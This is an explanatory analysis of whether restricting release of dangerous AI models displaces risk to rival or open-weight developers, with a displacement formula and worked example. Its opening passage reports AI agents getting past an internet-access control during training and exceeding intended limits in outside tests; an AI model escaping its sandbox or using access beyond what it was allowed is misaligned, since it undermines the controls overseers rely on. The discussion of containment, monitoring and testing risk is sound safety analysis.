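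OpenAI has also disclosed that in separate tests by two outside partners, its models reached the public internet and went beyond the intended limits.

In another incident, on 20 September, an OpenAI agent got past a control on internet access during training and sent questions to an outside chatbot, the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (September 2026). OpenAI stopped the affected run and paused other work. Less than a month earlier, it had announced stricter controls in response to the Hugging Face attack.

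### Why limits on release could not prevent this

Limits on release apply after a company has trained and tested a model, so they could not have prevented harm at those stages. Filters could have helped, but the companies had switched them off during the tests to measure what the models could do. Anthropic says the safeguards on its public models would have blocked the behaviour.

Testing whether a model is safe to release can therefore create a risk. The company has to run the model without its usual protections, on tasks that reward it for breaking into computers. If the sandbox fails, the test causes the kind of harm it was meant to prevent. A compute cap or successful capability removal could reduce this danger by making the model less capable before testing begins. Testers can also reduce it by isolating a powerful model better and monitoring it continuously.

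Not all of these incidents should be counted as displaced risk, because companies train and test models whether or not they restrict release. Much of the danger would have existed anyway, and a release limit does not remove it. The limit increases risk inside the company only if it leads to more internal work, for example if staff run more research agents on a withheld model because the company can't sell it. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic attributes its incidents to such a change.

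### Displacement and ordinary spread

Even if a rival eventually matches a restricted model, the lag of four to seven months gives defenders time to fix known flaws, but only if they work quickly.

The spread of these abilities can also help defenders. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself against OpenAI's agents, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, says systems that stop one attack can also stop many others. Papadatos, a critic quoted in the article, replies that attackers adapt faster than defenders, since a criminal group can change tactics in a week and a hospital can't.

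Open-weight developers also imitated models that nobody had restricted in this way. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* finds that they took more than a year to match GPT-4. Their first really capable reasoning model came about four months after OpenAI introduced o1-preview, although it did not fully catch up. OpenAI had sold access to both GPT-4 and o1-preview, so withholding them from customers can't have caused the imitation.

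Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June, four days after the American government suspended access to Fable 5. Training a model takes weeks or months, so Z.ai must have started before the suspension. The release therefore doesn't show that the suspension moved dangerous abilities to a Chinese model. At most, the suspension could have affected the release date or the number of people who switched to GLM-5.2.

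The share of risk that a limit displaces is

d = (R₁ − R₀) / (Q₀ − Q₁),

where Q is the risk from the limited developer and R is the risk from everyone else. The subscript 1 means with the limit, and 0 means without it over the same period. If d is 0, nothing has moved. If it is 1, the increase elsewhere cancels the whole reduction, and if it is above 1, the limit has made matters worse.

Suppose a limit lowers one developer's risk from 10 units to 4, and its rivals' risk rises from 5 to 9 during the year. If the rivals' risk would have reached 8 without the limit, the limit added only 1 unit to their risk for the 6 it removed, so d is one sixth. Comparing the rivals' risk before and after the limit would attribute all 4 units of the increase to it and give a d of two thirds. Researchers can observe the rise from 5 to 9, but they have to estimate what the rivals' risk would have been without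 the limit.

Comparing different abilities could help with that estimate. If restrictions on hacking encouraged rivals to develop the missing abilities, open-weight models should have started catching up faster on hacking than on unrestricted abilities. Epoch AI's latest estimates put open-weight models six to seven months behind on hacking and about seven months behind on furniture assembly, which does not suggest such an effect. But the two tests measure very different abilities, and neither estimate shows how the lag changed after the restrictions began. Restrictions might also lengthen the hacking lag by making distillation harder, which would hide any extra effort by rivals.

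Evidence about people's decisions would be more direct. Researchers could check whether customers who lost access to Fable 5 in June used other models for the same work, and whether they went back when it returned on 1 July. They could also look for developers who hired more staff or bought more chips because a competitor had withheld a model. For export controls, they could compare China's investment in chips before and after October 2022 with its investment in other strategic industries that faced no new controls. If investment in chips grew more, that would suggest the controls had encouraged substitutes, though China might have given chips priority anyway.
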